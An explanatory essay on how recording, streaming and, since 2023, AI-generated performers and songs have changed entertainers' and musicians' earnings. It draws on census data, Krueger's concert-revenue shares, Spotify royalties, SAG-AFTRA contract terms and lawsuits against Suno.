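Local television made stars of entertainers such as Korla Pandit, who played the organ in a jewelled turban and pretended to be Indian. He appeared several times a week on the Los Angeles station KTLA, and readers of a local television guide voted him the local personality who most deserved national recognition. He tried for a national career and failed, and by the 1960s he was reportedly giving piano lessons and playing at shopping mall openings.

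Many other local performers faced the same change in their market. In 1956 Ampex showed a videotape recorder at a trade fair, and stations immediately ordered more than 70. CBS began using the machine that year, and the other networks followed in 1957. Until then, a station that wanted a good organist every afternoon had to find one nearby. With tape, it could broadcast a programme made in Los Angeles or New York at almost the same quality, and production soon moved to those two cities. New cables that carried live programmes between stations also helped cause the move.

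Live television had given performers a larger audience but left no lasting copy of their work, so each city still needed its own performers, who had to appear again for every programme. Videotape allowed any station to broadcast a recorded performance. Local stars had been paid well because they had a large audience that distant performers could not easily reach, and tape let those performers reach it. People kept watching television, but the income from their viewing now went to national stars instead of local ones.

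Koenig's figures follow this sequence. The gap in top pay between places with and without early stations is present in the 1949 data and gone by 1969. Its disappearance supports the study, because a city that was simply growing richer would probably have kept its lead after local filming ended. When Koenig groups the data by state in the appendix, however, the gap almost disappears in 1960 but partly returns in 1970. National production in California and New York may explain this, since state figures combine Los Angeles and New York City with their surroundings.

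The study measures the loss of local stars better than the rise of national ones. Koenig adjusts for how well each place suited filming, using its share of film-making in 1920, so that the two production centres do not distort the comparison. In his longer draft, he mentions that top incomes in the centres grew quickly but gives no figures. Recorded music had already produced a similar pattern in Hollywood, where some 200 well-paid studio players supplied the sound for theatres across the country.

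### Limits of the evidence

Census takers asked about wages once every ten years, and only the 1950 census falls within the period of live local television. The main result therefore depends on what people earned in 1949. The data also leave out business income, which matters for entertainers who worked for themselves or owned a share of their shows. The census did not record exact wages above a certain level, so Koenig can count how many entertainers reached the national top 1 per cent but has to estimate how much the biggest stars earned. Both gaps probably hide some of the stars' gains.

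The 13 per cent fall does not measure what recording did to musicians, because they are only one of the five occupations and Koenig does not report a separate result for them. Television may have affected them differently from comedians or dancers. Radio and records had already carried music far beyond the concert hall, so television probably added less to a musician's reach than to that of an act people had to see. The pit orchestras had also lost most of their jobs before the period Koenig studied.

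The results also come from an occupation that meets Rosen's second condition unusually well. In the American Economic Association's *Testing the "superstar hypothesis"* (2023), Koenig says that superstar effects do not arise where two mediocre people can do as much as one very good one. In such work, greater reach could still eliminate jobs without creating stars.

The study provides little information about the people who left entertainment. Few entertainers seem to have moved between areas in response to television, and Koenig calculates that migration could explain at most a quarter of the rise in top earners. But the census records people's current occupations, so a fall of 13 per cent could mean that performers lost their jobs or that fewer young people took up the trade. A dancer who became a shop assistant appears in the next census as a shop assistant, with no record of her earlier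 earnings. The government's study of Washington's cinema musicians traced individuals into their new jobs, but it had no similar city without sound film for comparison.

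## Streaming, concerts and musicians' incomes

Videotape made it cheap to repeat a television programme, but a station still had to buy the tape and broadcast it. When recorded music moved onto the internet in the late 1990s, the cost of making another copy and sending it anywhere in the world fell almost to nothing. Album sales dropped, and musicians came to depend more on concerts, where a few stars take most of the money. Even so, musicians make up about the same share of the American workforce as they did in 1970.

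### Counting musicians since 1900

No single American count of musicians covers the whole period. Until 1960 the U.S. Census Bureau put musicians and music teachers in one category. The later figures come from the National Endowment for the Arts, the federal arts agency, which leaves out the teachers. The number for 2000 comes from a copy of one of the agency's tables in Foresight Trendscan's *Artists in the US Workforce* (2009), and the number for 2023 comes from the agency's *Who Are the Artists?* (2025). Working back from the agency's growth rates gives the numbers for 1970 and 1980. The rates per 100,000 people use official population figures.

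| Year | Who is counted | Number | Per 100,000 people | Share of workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | Musicians and music teachers | 92,000 | 121 | 0.32% |
| 1910 | Same | 139,000 | 151 | 0.37% |
| 1920 | Same | 130,000 | 123 | 0.31% |
| 1930 | Same | 165,000 | 134 | 0.34% |
| 1940 | Same | 167,000 | 126 | 0.32% |
| 1950 | Same | 166,000 | 110 | 0.28% |
| 1960 | Same | 198,000 | 110 | 0.29% |
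| 1970 | Musicians and composers | about 99,500 | 49 | 0.125% |
| 1980 | Same | about 140,500 | 62 | 0.136% |
| 1990 | Same | 148,000 | 60 | 0.121% |
| 2000 | Same | 170,000 | 60 | not given |
| 2023 | Musicians, music directors and composers | 230,000 | 69 | about 0.13% |

The number appears to halve between 1960 and 1970, probably mostly because the category changed. The number per head fell by 27 per cent between 1910 and 1950 in the first series, and rose by about 40 per cent between 1970 and 2023 in the second, mostly in the 1970s. The rise before 1910 is less certain because, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Comparative Occupation Statistics, 1870-1930*, earlier occupation counts are only roughly comparable with later ones.

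The jobs lost to sound film barely show up in these figures. Theatres cut about 15,000 musicians' jobs between 1929 and 1934, yet the census counted slightly more musicians in 1940 than in 1930. This is partly because the count includes people who were out of work, and partly because a dismissed cinema pianist who began giving lessons stayed in the same category. The 1940 census also changed the definition of a worker from anyone who reported an occupation to anyone who had a job or was looking for one. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Comparative Occupation and Industry Statistics, 1930 and 1940* adjusts the older figures for musicians by only 1 per cent, but that adjustment doesn't cover the new definition.

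Borowiecki and Dahl (2021), in *What makes an artist?*, count music teachers as musicians throughout and include only heads of household. They find that the share of musicians rose sharply late in the twentieth century and passed 0.5 per cent. That would support a recovery under a constant definition. But the figure is about four times the official share, and including teachers and counting only household heads may not explain so large a gap.

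The kind of work musicians get has changed more clearly than their number. In 1926, theatre pits gave 22,000 American musicians steady weekly wages. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Musicians and Singers* puts total employment at 169,800 jobs in 2024. Of these, 47 per cent were self-employment and 35 per cent were with religious, civic, professional and similar organisations. Performing arts companies and related businesses provided only 14 per cent, or about 24,000 jobs, although the population had almost tripled since 1926. Many musicians find only part-time or occasional work. The bureau counted 187,600 jobs in 2018, so the total fell by 9 per cent over six years that included the pandemic.

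### From selling records to selling tickets

After the file-sharing service Napster appeared in 1999, listeners could copy songs from one another's computers without paying. A free copy can replace a sale, but it can also attract a listener who later buys a concert ticket. Suppose a little-known band earns $1 on each of 1,000 albums. File sharing cuts its sales to 600, but 5,000 new people hear the songs and one in a hundred buys a concert ticket, which earns the band $10. The band loses $400 on albums and gains $500 on tickets. A star whom everybody already knows also loses album sales but gains few new listeners.

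Mortimer, Nosko and Sorensen, in *Supply Responses to Digital Distribution*, found that file sharing reduced album sales but increased small artists' income from live shows, perhaps because more people had heard of them. File sharing made almost no difference to the live income of large, well-known artists. Whether lesser-known musicians gained overall therefore depended on whether they could tour, which studio players and songwriters who did not perform could not easily do.

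Citigroup argued in a 2018 report that the decline of CDs and other physical formats led artists to tour more often, and that this drove much of the growth in concerts and festivals. American music revenue, including advertising on music radio and YouTube, reached $43 billion in 2017, matching its previous peak in 2006. According to The Fader's *A new report says artists got 12% of music industry profits* (2018), artists received 12 per cent of this total, or about $5.2 billion, up from 7 per cent in 2000, partly because of concerts. The "profits" in the headline are revenue.

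Dependence on concerts also made musicians more vulnerable when venues closed during the pandemic, even though people could still listen to recordings. The number of American musicians fell from 225,000 in 2019 to 206,000 in 2021, and the National Endowment for the Arts thinks the loss of live performances probably contributed. The number had recovered by 2023.

### Why live music became dearer

Economists had explained rising concert costs long before file sharing. In the 1960s, Baumol and Bowen argued that live performance must keep getting more expensive compared with manufactured goods, because a performance takes as much labour as it ever did. They used a Schubert quartet as an example, and their explanation became known as the cost disease.

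Suppose every worker earns $10 an hour, a factory worker makes one radio an hour, and a quartet performance takes three hours of labour. If labour is the only cost, a radio costs $10 and a performance $30. New machinery then lets the factory worker make two radios an hour, and wages rise to $20. The radio still costs $10, but the performance now costs $60. The players' work hasn't changed, but a hall that kept paying them $10 an hour would eventually lose them to the factory, where they could earn $20.

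If a performance takes *h* hours of labour and a worker makes *A* radios an hour, the performance costs *h* × *A* radios. Since *h* stays the same, the performance's price in radios rises at the same rate as *A*. If *A* grows 2 per cent a year, the performance costs 2.7 times as many radios after 50 years.

Recording spreads the players' wages over every copy. At $20 an hour, the quartet's labour costs 12 cents a seat in a 500-seat hall, but less than a hundredth of a cent per copy if a million copies are made. Rising wages therefore push up the price of a concert but hardly affect the price of a copy, so the gap between them widens even if copying gets no cheaper.

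The cost disease explains only part of the rise in ticket prices. Conversable Economist (2013), reporting on a talk by the Princeton economist Alan Krueger, says ticket prices have risen about 400 per cent since the early 1980s, while prices in general have risen about 150 per cent. Tickets therefore cost five times as much and other goods two and a half times as much, so ticket prices roughly doubled in real terms. The cost disease alone would have caused this only if real wages had also doubled, but the typical American worker's pay rose far less.

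Large tours can also escape cost disease, because amplification lets the same four musicians play to 50,000 people instead of 500. Orchestras and small clubs can't expand their audiences this way. Star tickets probably cost more mainly because fans will pay more to see a star. File sharing may also have raised prices. A band that earns well from albums has a reason to keep tickets cheap, since concertgoers may buy the record, but that reason weakens when albums earn little.

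### Who received the concert money

Krueger, who wrote *Rockonomics* (2019), used box-office data from the trade publication Pollstar to measure how concert revenue was divided among acts. Littlewood's review of the book (2020) gives the top 1 per cent's share in 1982 and 2017. The slides for a talk by Krueger (2018) also give the share for 1987, and Econlib (2007) quotes the figures for 2003 from his work with Marie Connolly. The Dangerous Economist (2019) quotes a newspaper report that gives the top 5 per cent's share in 2017.

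| Year | Top 1% of acts | Next 4% | Other 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 26% | 36% | 38% |
| 1987 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 2003 | 56% | 28% | 16% |
| 2017 | 60% | 25% | 15% |

The average act in the top 1 per cent took in 65 times as much as the average act in the bottom 95 per cent in 1982, and 380 times as much in 2017. Even the acts just below the top fell further behind. Krueger meant this when he wrote that "the middle has dropped out of music".

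Free digital copies cannot have started the rise in the top 1 per cent's share, because 14 of the 34 percentage points came by 1987, long before Napster. Another 16 came by 2003, when paid streaming had barely begun. Mortimer and colleagues found that file sharing did little for big stars' live income, which also suggests that free copies were not the main cause.

Krueger's shares show that most acts fell far behind the stars, but not that they earned less than before, because a smaller share of a larger total can be more money. Suppose acts sold the same number of tickets at the end of the period as at the beginning, at twice the real price. For every $100 of concert revenue in 1982 there would be $200 at the end, and the bottom 95 per cent of acts would get $30 instead of $38. If ticket sales had also grown by 27 per cent, they would get $38 again.

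Econlib reasonably objects that the data may leave out the smallest acts, but including them would probably make the top share larger. If Pollstar covered only one act in five and the others earned almost nothing, the top 1 per cent of all acts would be the top 5 per cent in the data, which took 85 per cent of the revenue in 2017. Econlib also counts 10 of the 15 highest-earning tours of 2002 as holdovers from the baby boomers' teenage years. Those bands became famous when a few record companies and radio stations decided what most people heard, so the dominance of a few stars might have ended when those bands stopped touring. But in 2019 the newspaper named Beyoncé and Taylor Swift among the stars taking a growing share.

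### How streaming income is divided

The streaming service Spotify paid the music industry more than $11 billion in 2025. It reports that independent artists and labels generated about half of this, and that more than 13,800 artists generated at least $100,000 each. *Spotify Announce Record-Breaking Royalty Payouts in 2026 Loud & Clear Report* (Moderelli, 2026) gives the numbers of artists above $1 million and $10 million. The last column multiplies the number of artists in each band by the band's minimum.

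| Royalties generated in 2025 | Artists | Minimum total |
|---|---|---|
| Over $10 million | 80 | $0.80 billion |
| $1 million to $10 million | 1,420 | $1.42 billion |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 12,300 | $1.23 billion |
| All above $100,000 | 13,800 | $3.45 billion |

These artists therefore generated at least 31 per cent of the payouts. The share must be higher, since most of them generated more than the minimum for their band. If incomes within the two lower bands follow the Pareto distribution that Koenig used for entertainers' wages, those bands generated about $6.5 billion. Adding at least $0.8 billion from the top 80 brings the 13,800 artists' share to roughly two-thirds of all payouts.

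Royalties are also spread very unequally within this group. The number of artists falls by a factor of 9 from $100,000 to $1 million in royalties, and by a factor of 19 from $1 million to $10 million. In the invented example of performers' pay after television, the number of performers fell by a factor of 32 with a tenfold rise in pay. Krueger estimated that the top 0.1 per cent of musicians received about half of all recorded and streaming sales, according to getAbstract's summary of his book.

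None of these figures measures what artists took home. RouteNote, a music distributor, points out that Spotify pays rights holders, who may pass on only part of the money. If a label keeps 80 per cent of $100,000 and a four-piece band splits the rest equally, each member receives $5,000.

Recording contracts can make musicians' earnings more or less concentrated than listening. Suppose one act gets 90 per cent of the streams and keeps a fifth of its royalties, while another gets 10 per cent and keeps nine-tenths because it releases its own music. Out of every $100 in royalties, the first act receives $18 and the second $9, so the first earns twice as much from nine times as many streams. Concerts can make earnings more concentrated than listening, because a star can charge several times as much for a ticket as an unknown act, whereas a streaming subscriber pays nothing extra to hear a star.

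Cheap distribution has probably let more musicians earn something. An act with a thousand fans scattered across several countries could hardly have sold them records when someone had to press, ship and stock the discs. The large share generated by independents and the extra live earnings that file sharing brought to small artists both fit this, although the independent category includes sizeable labels as well as people who release their own songs.

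Spotify's comparison with 2015, when only one artist generated more than $10 million, is weaker evidence. As total payouts grow, more artists pass any fixed sum even if everyone's share stays the same. If the total doubled, an artist who had generated $50,000 would generate $100,000 with the same share. The company's figures show that more artists are successful, but not that the money is divided more equally.

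### What musicians earn

Concerts replaced some of the income that touring artists lost from records, but they did not make music a well-paid occupation. In 2023 the median full-time musician earned $53,910, 12 per cent less than the median for all full-time workers, according to the National Endowment for the Arts' *What Are the Earnings for Artists and Other Cultural Workers?* (2025). Part-time musicians earned $16,200, compared with $19,330 for all part-time workers. These figures include earnings from any other jobs the musicians had.

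Musicians are also better educated than most workers. The National Endowment for the Arts reports that 24 per cent have at least a master's degree, compared with 15 per cent of the labour force. Full-time workers with that much education earned a median of $100,800. On that comparison, the 12 per cent gap understates the income the typical musician gives up.

Musicians look much better off when measured by hourly pay. In 2024 the median for musicians and singers was $42.45, compared with $23.80 for all occupations, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A full-time year of 2,080 hours at that rate would bring in about $88,000, but few musicians are paid for that many hours. The median also leaves out the self-employed, so it covers an orchestra player with a salary but not a singer who plays bars for a share of the door. WageDex's *Musicians and Singers Pay* shows that the survey behind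 the median covered only 36,180 jobs in 2025, about a fifth of the 169,800 counted the year before.

Annual averages are lower, with Data USA's *Musicians and singers* giving $39,480 for 2024, 44 per cent below the average for all occupations. That may be too high for musicians as a whole, because government surveys record only a person's main job and so miss people such as a shop assistant who plays at weekends. SMU DataArts argues that federal statistics leave out many low-income artists.

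Commercial music also did not bring in enough money to support everyone who worked in it. Krueger counted about 213,000 American musicians in 2016. Artists received $5.2 billion from the American music industry in 2017, or about $24,000 per musician if shared equally. If the top 1 per cent had taken 60 per cent of it, as they did with concert revenue, the others would have averaged less than $10,000. Their actual average from commercial music was probably even lower, because some of the money went to foreign artists. Most musicians therefore needed other income, such as church work, private events, teaching or a job outside music.

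## Synthetic performers in film and music since 2023

Records and videotape copied finished performances, so each new song or programme still needed performers. Some instruments copied a player's sound instead. The Mellotron, a keyboard of the 1960s, played short tape recordings of real instruments, one for each key. Some people wanted it banned because they feared it would replace session string players, according to TechRadar's *I'm old enough to remember when musicians wanted to ban synths* (2026). In 1982 members of the British Musicians' Union wanted to ban synthesizers and drum machines to protect jobs. One person with a synthesizer could do work that might have gone to several players, but still had to choose the notes. AI systems that have spread since 2023 can generate the notes too, and others can generate a face, a voice and an acted scene.

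### From past work to new performances

To make a digital replica, a studio photographs one actor from many angles or records the actor's voice, and software uses this material to create scenes and lines that the actor never performed. In its contract for commercials, SAG-AFTRA (2025), the American union of film, television and radio performers, defines a replica as a program that can "independently generate new performances". A replica therefore copies the ability to perform, but only as one particular person. Because that person is identifiable, he or she can refuse consent or ask for money.

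A synthetic performer is an AI-generated character who looks human but is not recognisable as any real person. The best-known example is the actress Tilly Norwood. To make such a character, a company trains an AI model on a large collection of images, video or sound, adjusting the model's internal numbers until its output resembles the examples. A producer then describes the character in words, and the model generates it. The performer draws on the work of everyone in the training material, but the result does not show whose work mattered most.

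Song generators work in much the same way. Scientific American reports that Suno, which makes songs from written prompts, has acknowledged in court that it had to train its model on "tens of millions of recordings". PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026) describes a court filing in which Suno also admitted using a program to download training audio from YouTube. Suno's songs therefore draw on the work of the singers, players, songwriters and producers of those recordings. In March 2026 Suno added a feature closer to a replica, which lets subscribers generate songs in an AI version of their own voice.

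In film, a producer can often choose between a replica of an actor and a synthetic performer. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, told TheWrap in *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* that he sees "very little distinction between the two in terms of capabilities". The main difference is that the producer has to ask and pay the actor to use a replica. If the union made replicas expensive but required no payment for synthetic performers, producers would have a reason to switch.

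### Consent after the 2023 strike

SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, quotes its chief lawyer as saying that in January 2023 the Hollywood studios maintained they needed no consent to create or use digital replicas of actors. The Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, reports that the studios wanted to scan background actors, pay them for half a day and use the replicas for any purpose, including training AI. The actors went on strike for nearly four months. The union's president, Fran Drescher, called informed consent and compensation a "deal breaker", according to Fortune (2023).

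The contract that ended the strike required both for most uses of replicas. For synthetic performers, it required only that a studio notify the union and bargain. It also did not stop studios from training AI on actors' work. Crabtree-Ireland later said that the union had wanted such a limit but could not win it even by striking (No Film School's *SAG Lays Out What AI Protections It Will Seek In The Future*).

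Some well-known members thought the contract's AI protections were too weak. The actor Matthew Modine called the contract "purposefully vague". Justine Bateman wanted it to define a performer as a human being, as the writers' and directors' contracts had done for their own members (KCRW's *Inside the SAG-AFTRA’s contract’s AI language*). Drescher answered that the union needed to have some language in the contract before it could build on it (Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA leaders defend AI protections* (2023)). The deal was approved with 78.33 per cent of the vote (DLA Piper's *Inside the SAG-AFTRA collective bargaining agreement* (2023)).

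Requiring consent protects a star better than it protects an actor who needs the job. Under the union's later contract for commercials, a performer who is first asked for consent on the day of the work may refuse in good faith, but the producer may then end the engagement as long as the performer receives that day's pay. A famous actor whom the advertiser particularly wants can refuse safely, but an extra who refuses may lose the work.

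### A price for replicas and synthetics in advertising

The commercials contract runs for three years from April 2025. It requires a producer to pay the performer at least 1.5 session fees for each commercial that contains a new AI performance by his or her replica, plus the usual fees for showing the commercial. The rule does not apply if the performer's session pay already covered that performance.

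The contract also forbids producers from using a synthetic performer mainly to save on labor costs. A producer who breaks this rule must pay the union's pension and health plans what a human would have earned. Even when the use is permitted, the producer of a commercial with a synthetic performer and at least one human on camera owes the plans 1.5 session fees, the contributions due on those fees, and any applicable fees for showing the commercial.

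Suppose a session fee is $1,000 and the producer pays the contract's standard benefit contribution of 23.5 per cent. Leaving out the fees for showing the commercial, the costs would be:

| Performance (session fee invented) | Fee | Benefit contribution | Total | Who receives the fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, one session | $1,000 | $235 | $1,235 | The performer |
| Digital replica | $1,500 | $352.50 | $1,852.50 | The performer whom it copies |
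| Synthetic performer beside a human | $1,500 | $352.50 | $1,852.50 | The benefit plans |

An advertiser would therefore pay $617.50 more for the synthetic performer than for a person hired for one session. SAG-AFTRA says the deal removes the economic advantage of using synthetics. That is true of performers' pay, but a producer may also save on travel, costumes and studio time. If these savings came to $5,000, the synthetic performer would still cost $4,382.50 less overall.

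Producers are likely to save the most when a commercial has no people in it, because they can cancel the whole shoot. But the contract sets no fee for these commercials and only requires the two sides to bargain in good faith over a contribution.

Like the musicians' royalty fund of 1943, the charge on synthetics goes into a common pool instead of to whoever would have had the job. The contract also requires producers to get the union's consent before training generative AI on members' work in commercials, and both sides acknowledged that the word "performer" refers only to humans. The union had failed to get either term in film and television.

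### The "Tilly tax" in the 2026 film talks

During contract negotiations, SAG-AFTRA sought a similar charge in film and television. The so-called Tilly tax, named after Tilly Norwood, would have made a synthetic performer cost as much as a real actor (Swezey 2026, *Actors union is bargaining for ‘Tilly tax’ on AI film characters*). Crabtree-Ireland argued that producers needed a financial reason to keep hiring people.

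The studios refused. Two studio sources told TheWrap that the charge was a "nonstarter" for the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios and streaming services. They said that studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical, and studios have long resisted writing rules for technology before its uses are established. Both sources were anonymous, but the agreement supports their account because it contains no fixed charge. The two sides reached it on 2 May, after talks that began in February (AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026)).

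The agreed terms, set out in the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), work as follows:

- **Value.** Producers state that they do not intend to put a synthetic in a role that a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value". It must also add significant value compared with a digital replica.
- **Notice and bargaining.** A producer who wants to use a synthetic must tell the union and bargain with it on a strict schedule.
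- **Arbitration and damages.** If a producer breaks these commitments, the union can take the case to an arbitrator. The damages may exceed what an actor would have earned in the role.

The comparison with a replica closes a loophole for producers, who might otherwise argue that only a synthetic performer can do a stunt that is too dangerous for a person. The union can answer that a replica of a real stunt performer could do it, with that performer's consent and for a fee.

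The agreement also tightened the rules on replicas. A studio that makes a replica from ordinary footage must now follow the same rules as if it had scanned the actor. If an actor supplies a replica made elsewhere, the studio must pay at least the daily minimum to use it. For films that start shooting from July 2027, a studio also needs consent to use a replica to dub an actor into another language. Studios cannot use replicas to get round a strike when the actors concerned could refuse to work. American radio stations faced no such rule in the 1940s and kept playing records through the musicians' strikes.

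The union got much less on training than it did in advertising. A studio that sells an outside company a licence to train a public AI system on its films must notify the union and, if asked, discuss the licence. The union cannot block the sale, and the clause does not cover studios that train their own models on their films.

### How well arbitration replaces the tax

The Tilly tax would have been a certain cost, whereas a producer pays damages only if the union brings a case and wins. For a role that would have paid an actor $50,000, the tax would have been $50,000. If the union has a 40 per cent chance of winning damages of one and a half times the actor's pay, the producer's expected cost is 0.4 × $75,000 = $30,000. Expected damages match the tax only when *p* × *m* = 1, where *p* is the union's chance of winning and *m* is the award as a multiple of the actor's pay. With a 40 per cent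 chance, the award would have to be two and a half times the actor's pay.

Delay adds to the cost. Crabtree-Ireland expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, which a producer would have to fit around bookings for studios, locations and crew. In the example, if the delay cost the producer $20,000, the new process would deter the use of synthetic performers as much as the tax would. A large production could easily lose more than that, but a small one that planned ahead might lose nothing.

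Critics inside the union say the "significant additional value" test is too vague to hold and that studios will probe its limits, according to RedShark News' *No more strikes?* (2026). People involved told TheWrap that the contract contains no agreed definition. Crabtree-Ireland replies that the uncertainty deters studios because they cannot know how an arbitrator will judge their reasons. His answer is fair while the wording is untested, but each arbitration will make the next one easier to predict. An early win for a studio would show others what they can safely do.

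The second complaint is about the contract's length. It runs from July 2026 to the end of June 2030, a year longer than usual, and the union gave up the right to strike over AI until then. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), a hostile critic of the union's leadership, argues that this removes the threat of a strike during the years when AI is likely to replace the most actors. It adds that fewer than 12 per cent of members earn more than $26,470 a year from acting, the level at which they qualify for benefits.

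The studios had asked for the fourth year of the contract. SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) says the union agreed only once the studios had made it worthwhile for members. The gains included larger pension and health plan contributions and higher residuals, the payments actors receive when a film or programme is shown again (TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*). In an interview quoted by Netflix Junkie's *SAG-AFTRA Leaders Defend Four-Year Contract Amid AI Concerns* (2026), Crabtree-Ireland said the AI terms were strong enough to protect members for four years.

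The contract's length seems a more serious weakness than its wording. Arbitrators can clarify a vague phrase within months, but if synthetic performers become much better and cheaper in 2028, the union can enforce its existing terms but cannot strike for new ones until the contract expires.

Members approved the contract in June by 91.42 per cent to 8.58 per cent, on a turnout of 19.25 per cent (Fuster, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*, 2026). A walkout never seemed likely, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026), so it is not known whether the studios would have accepted the tax to end a strike.

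### Many uploads, few listeners

Film studios had hardly begun to use synthetic performers when they signed this contract, but generated songs were already arriving on streaming services in huge numbers. Wendel (2026) reported in October, in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, that the French service Deezer, which uses software to detect these songs, was receiving nearly 90,000 fully generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. These tracks account for only 1 to 3 per cent of listening on the service.

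Much of the listening to AI-generated tracks is fake. Streaming services typically divide royalties according to how often each track is played, so fraudsters can upload thousands of songs and program computers to play them. Deezer found that up to 85 per cent of streams of generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. It does not pay royalties on the fraudulent streams it detects.

Suppose a streaming service divides $1 million among music owners in proportion to their streams, and generated tracks get 3 per cent of the streams. If the service pays for every stream, the people who uploaded generated tracks get $30,000. If it excludes 85 per cent of those tracks' streams as fraudulent, 97.45 of every 100 original streams still earn money, including 0.45 for generated tracks, and the uploaders get about $4,600. In this example, detecting fraud protects far more of human artists' income than persuading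 listeners to avoid generated songs would.

Deezer's figures may not apply to other services, because it keeps generated tracks out of its recommendations and playlists. The tracks would probably have more listeners on a service that recommended them. Comparing uploads with streams also exaggerates listeners' lack of interest, since all new tracks, including those by human musicians, compete with decades of older music. Deezer can count only the tracks its software detects, and it sells that software to other companies, which gives it a reason to publicise generated music as a problem.

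Listeners often don't know that they have saved generated music. In October 2026 more than 53,000 people moved to Deezer from other services, and nearly 57 per cent of them already had at least one fully generated track in their libraries, according to *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026). In the survey, 74 per cent of streaming users thought they had none. The 57 per cent figure is compatible with generated music's tiny share of listening because even a large library needs only one such track to count. If each saved track had a one in a thousand chance of being generated, a person with 840 tracks would have a 57 per cent chance of owning at least one.

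In an earlier Deezer survey, from November 2025, people heard two generated songs and one human one, and 97 per cent could not tell the difference. If passing meant labelling all three correctly, guessing would have given a pass rate of 12.5 per cent. Only 3 per cent passed, which suggests that the chosen songs were misleading, so the test probably overstates how hard it is to recognise generated music in general.

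### Lawsuits and licences

The record companies have sued the song generators for training on their recordings without permission. The generators rely on fair use, an American rule that allows some unlicensed copying. Several of the disputes have ended in deals:

| Record company | Position with Suno | Position with Udio |
|---|---|---|
| Warner | Settled in November 2025 | Deal reached |
| Universal | Suing | Deal reached |
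| Sony | Suing | Still in dispute in June 2026 |

By September 2026 Suno was training on licensed music under its agreement with Warner, according to Boisvert (2026), *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music*. Universal and Sony nonetheless filed a second suit against Suno on 18 September, over 60,202 more recordings (PayAuthors, *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno*, 2026). They argue that Suno found a roundabout way to train its newest models on unlicensed music (Campbell, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*, 2026). Sony has also filed a second suit against a music generator in New York, after a court refused to let it expand the first (Law360, *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*).

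Fair use was still undecided at the end of October. Suno then asked the court to pause the second suit until the judge had ruled on fair use in the first, which dates from June 2024 (PayAuthors, *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit*, 2026). *Humans 1, AI 0* (Green, 2026) reports that Suno has already lost a copyright case in Europe to GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and composers.

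The American ruling will affect the value of a licence. If training without permission is legal, Suno can still buy licences for good relations or better-quality files, but record companies cannot charge much for them. If it is illegal, the companies can set a price or refuse. A similar ruling in 1933 gave British record companies control over the public playing of their records. Musicians benefited only because the companies still needed them in the studio, but a company that licenses its old recordings for training does not need the musicians to play again.

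### Who receives the money

Suno had two million paying subscribers in February 2026 and was taking in $300 million a year, about $150 from each. Warner can share in that money through its agreement with Suno, but the people who played on Warner's records have to get their part from Warner. Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026) reports that the American Federation of Musicians sued both companies in June over money from AI settlements. The same union won the royalty fund in the 1940s by refusing to record, but this time the recordings already exist, so it has gone to court for a share.

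Even a generous licensing settlement would pay most musicians too little to replace their income, though it could be worthwhile for the owner of a large catalogue. If Suno paid a tenth of its revenue, $30 million a year, in equal parts to the owners of 30 million recordings, each recording would earn $1 a year. A company with a million recordings would receive $1 million a year, while a session player who had performed on 500 and was entitled to a tenth of their earnings would get $50.

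US copyright law does not currently protect music without a human author, so people who release fully generated songs may be unable to stop others from copying the music. They can still collect royalties from a streaming service that agrees to pay them.

### The CISAC forecast and the evidence so far

In 2024 CISAC, the international confederation of collecting societies for songwriters and other authors, published a study forecasting that generative AI would put nearly 25 per cent of music creators' revenue, as much as €4 billion, at risk by 2028. Deezer, which took part in the study, still cites it.

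Streaming has not followed the forecast so far. Late in 2026, generated tracks made up at most 3 per cent of listening on Deezer, and well under 1 per cent when most of the fraudulent streams are excluded. The 3 per cent share would have to nearly triple in each of the next two years to reach 25 per cent by late 2028. Spotify's royalty payments also reached a record in 2025. These figures do not refute the forecast, because it has two years to run and creators also earn from films, broadcasts and advertising. If an advertising agency replaced a composer with a generated track, streaming figures would not show it. Money "at risk" may also never be lost.

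Composers of jingles and podcast themes may be the first to lose work. Christopher White, a music theorist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, predicted in Scientific American that "most of those jobs are probably going to go away". His prediction is plausible because customers usually want something cheap and suitable, and may not care who made it. White also thinks AI could make live performance more attractive.

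Suno advertises its editing software, Suno Studio, as a way to generate a matching instrumental part without "the need to hire session musicians". This shows that Suno expects customers to save the cost of hiring players, but not how many sessions have been lost. Session players lose work when a producer cancels a booking and uses the software instead, but some customers, such as a teenager adding a bass line to a song made at home, would never have hired anyone.

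Deezer's November 2026 survey of 9,000 people in eight countries found that 69 per cent thought fully generated music threatened artists' livelihoods. The respondents were members of the general public, so their answers show what people fear or expect, not what musicians earn. In the United States, the share of people who call AI a valuable tool for making music fell by 17 percentage points in a year, to 37 per cent.

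Voice actors have fought over AI mainly through their contracts. By April 2025, SAG-AFTRA's video game performers had been on strike for more than nine months, with AI terms among the main issues, and the union had signed interim agreements covering more than 195 games. In October 2026, members approved new four-year contracts for television animation (Ray, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*) with stronger AI protections (Lang, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections*). These disputes show how seriously voice actors take the threat, but not how many roles have gone to AI.

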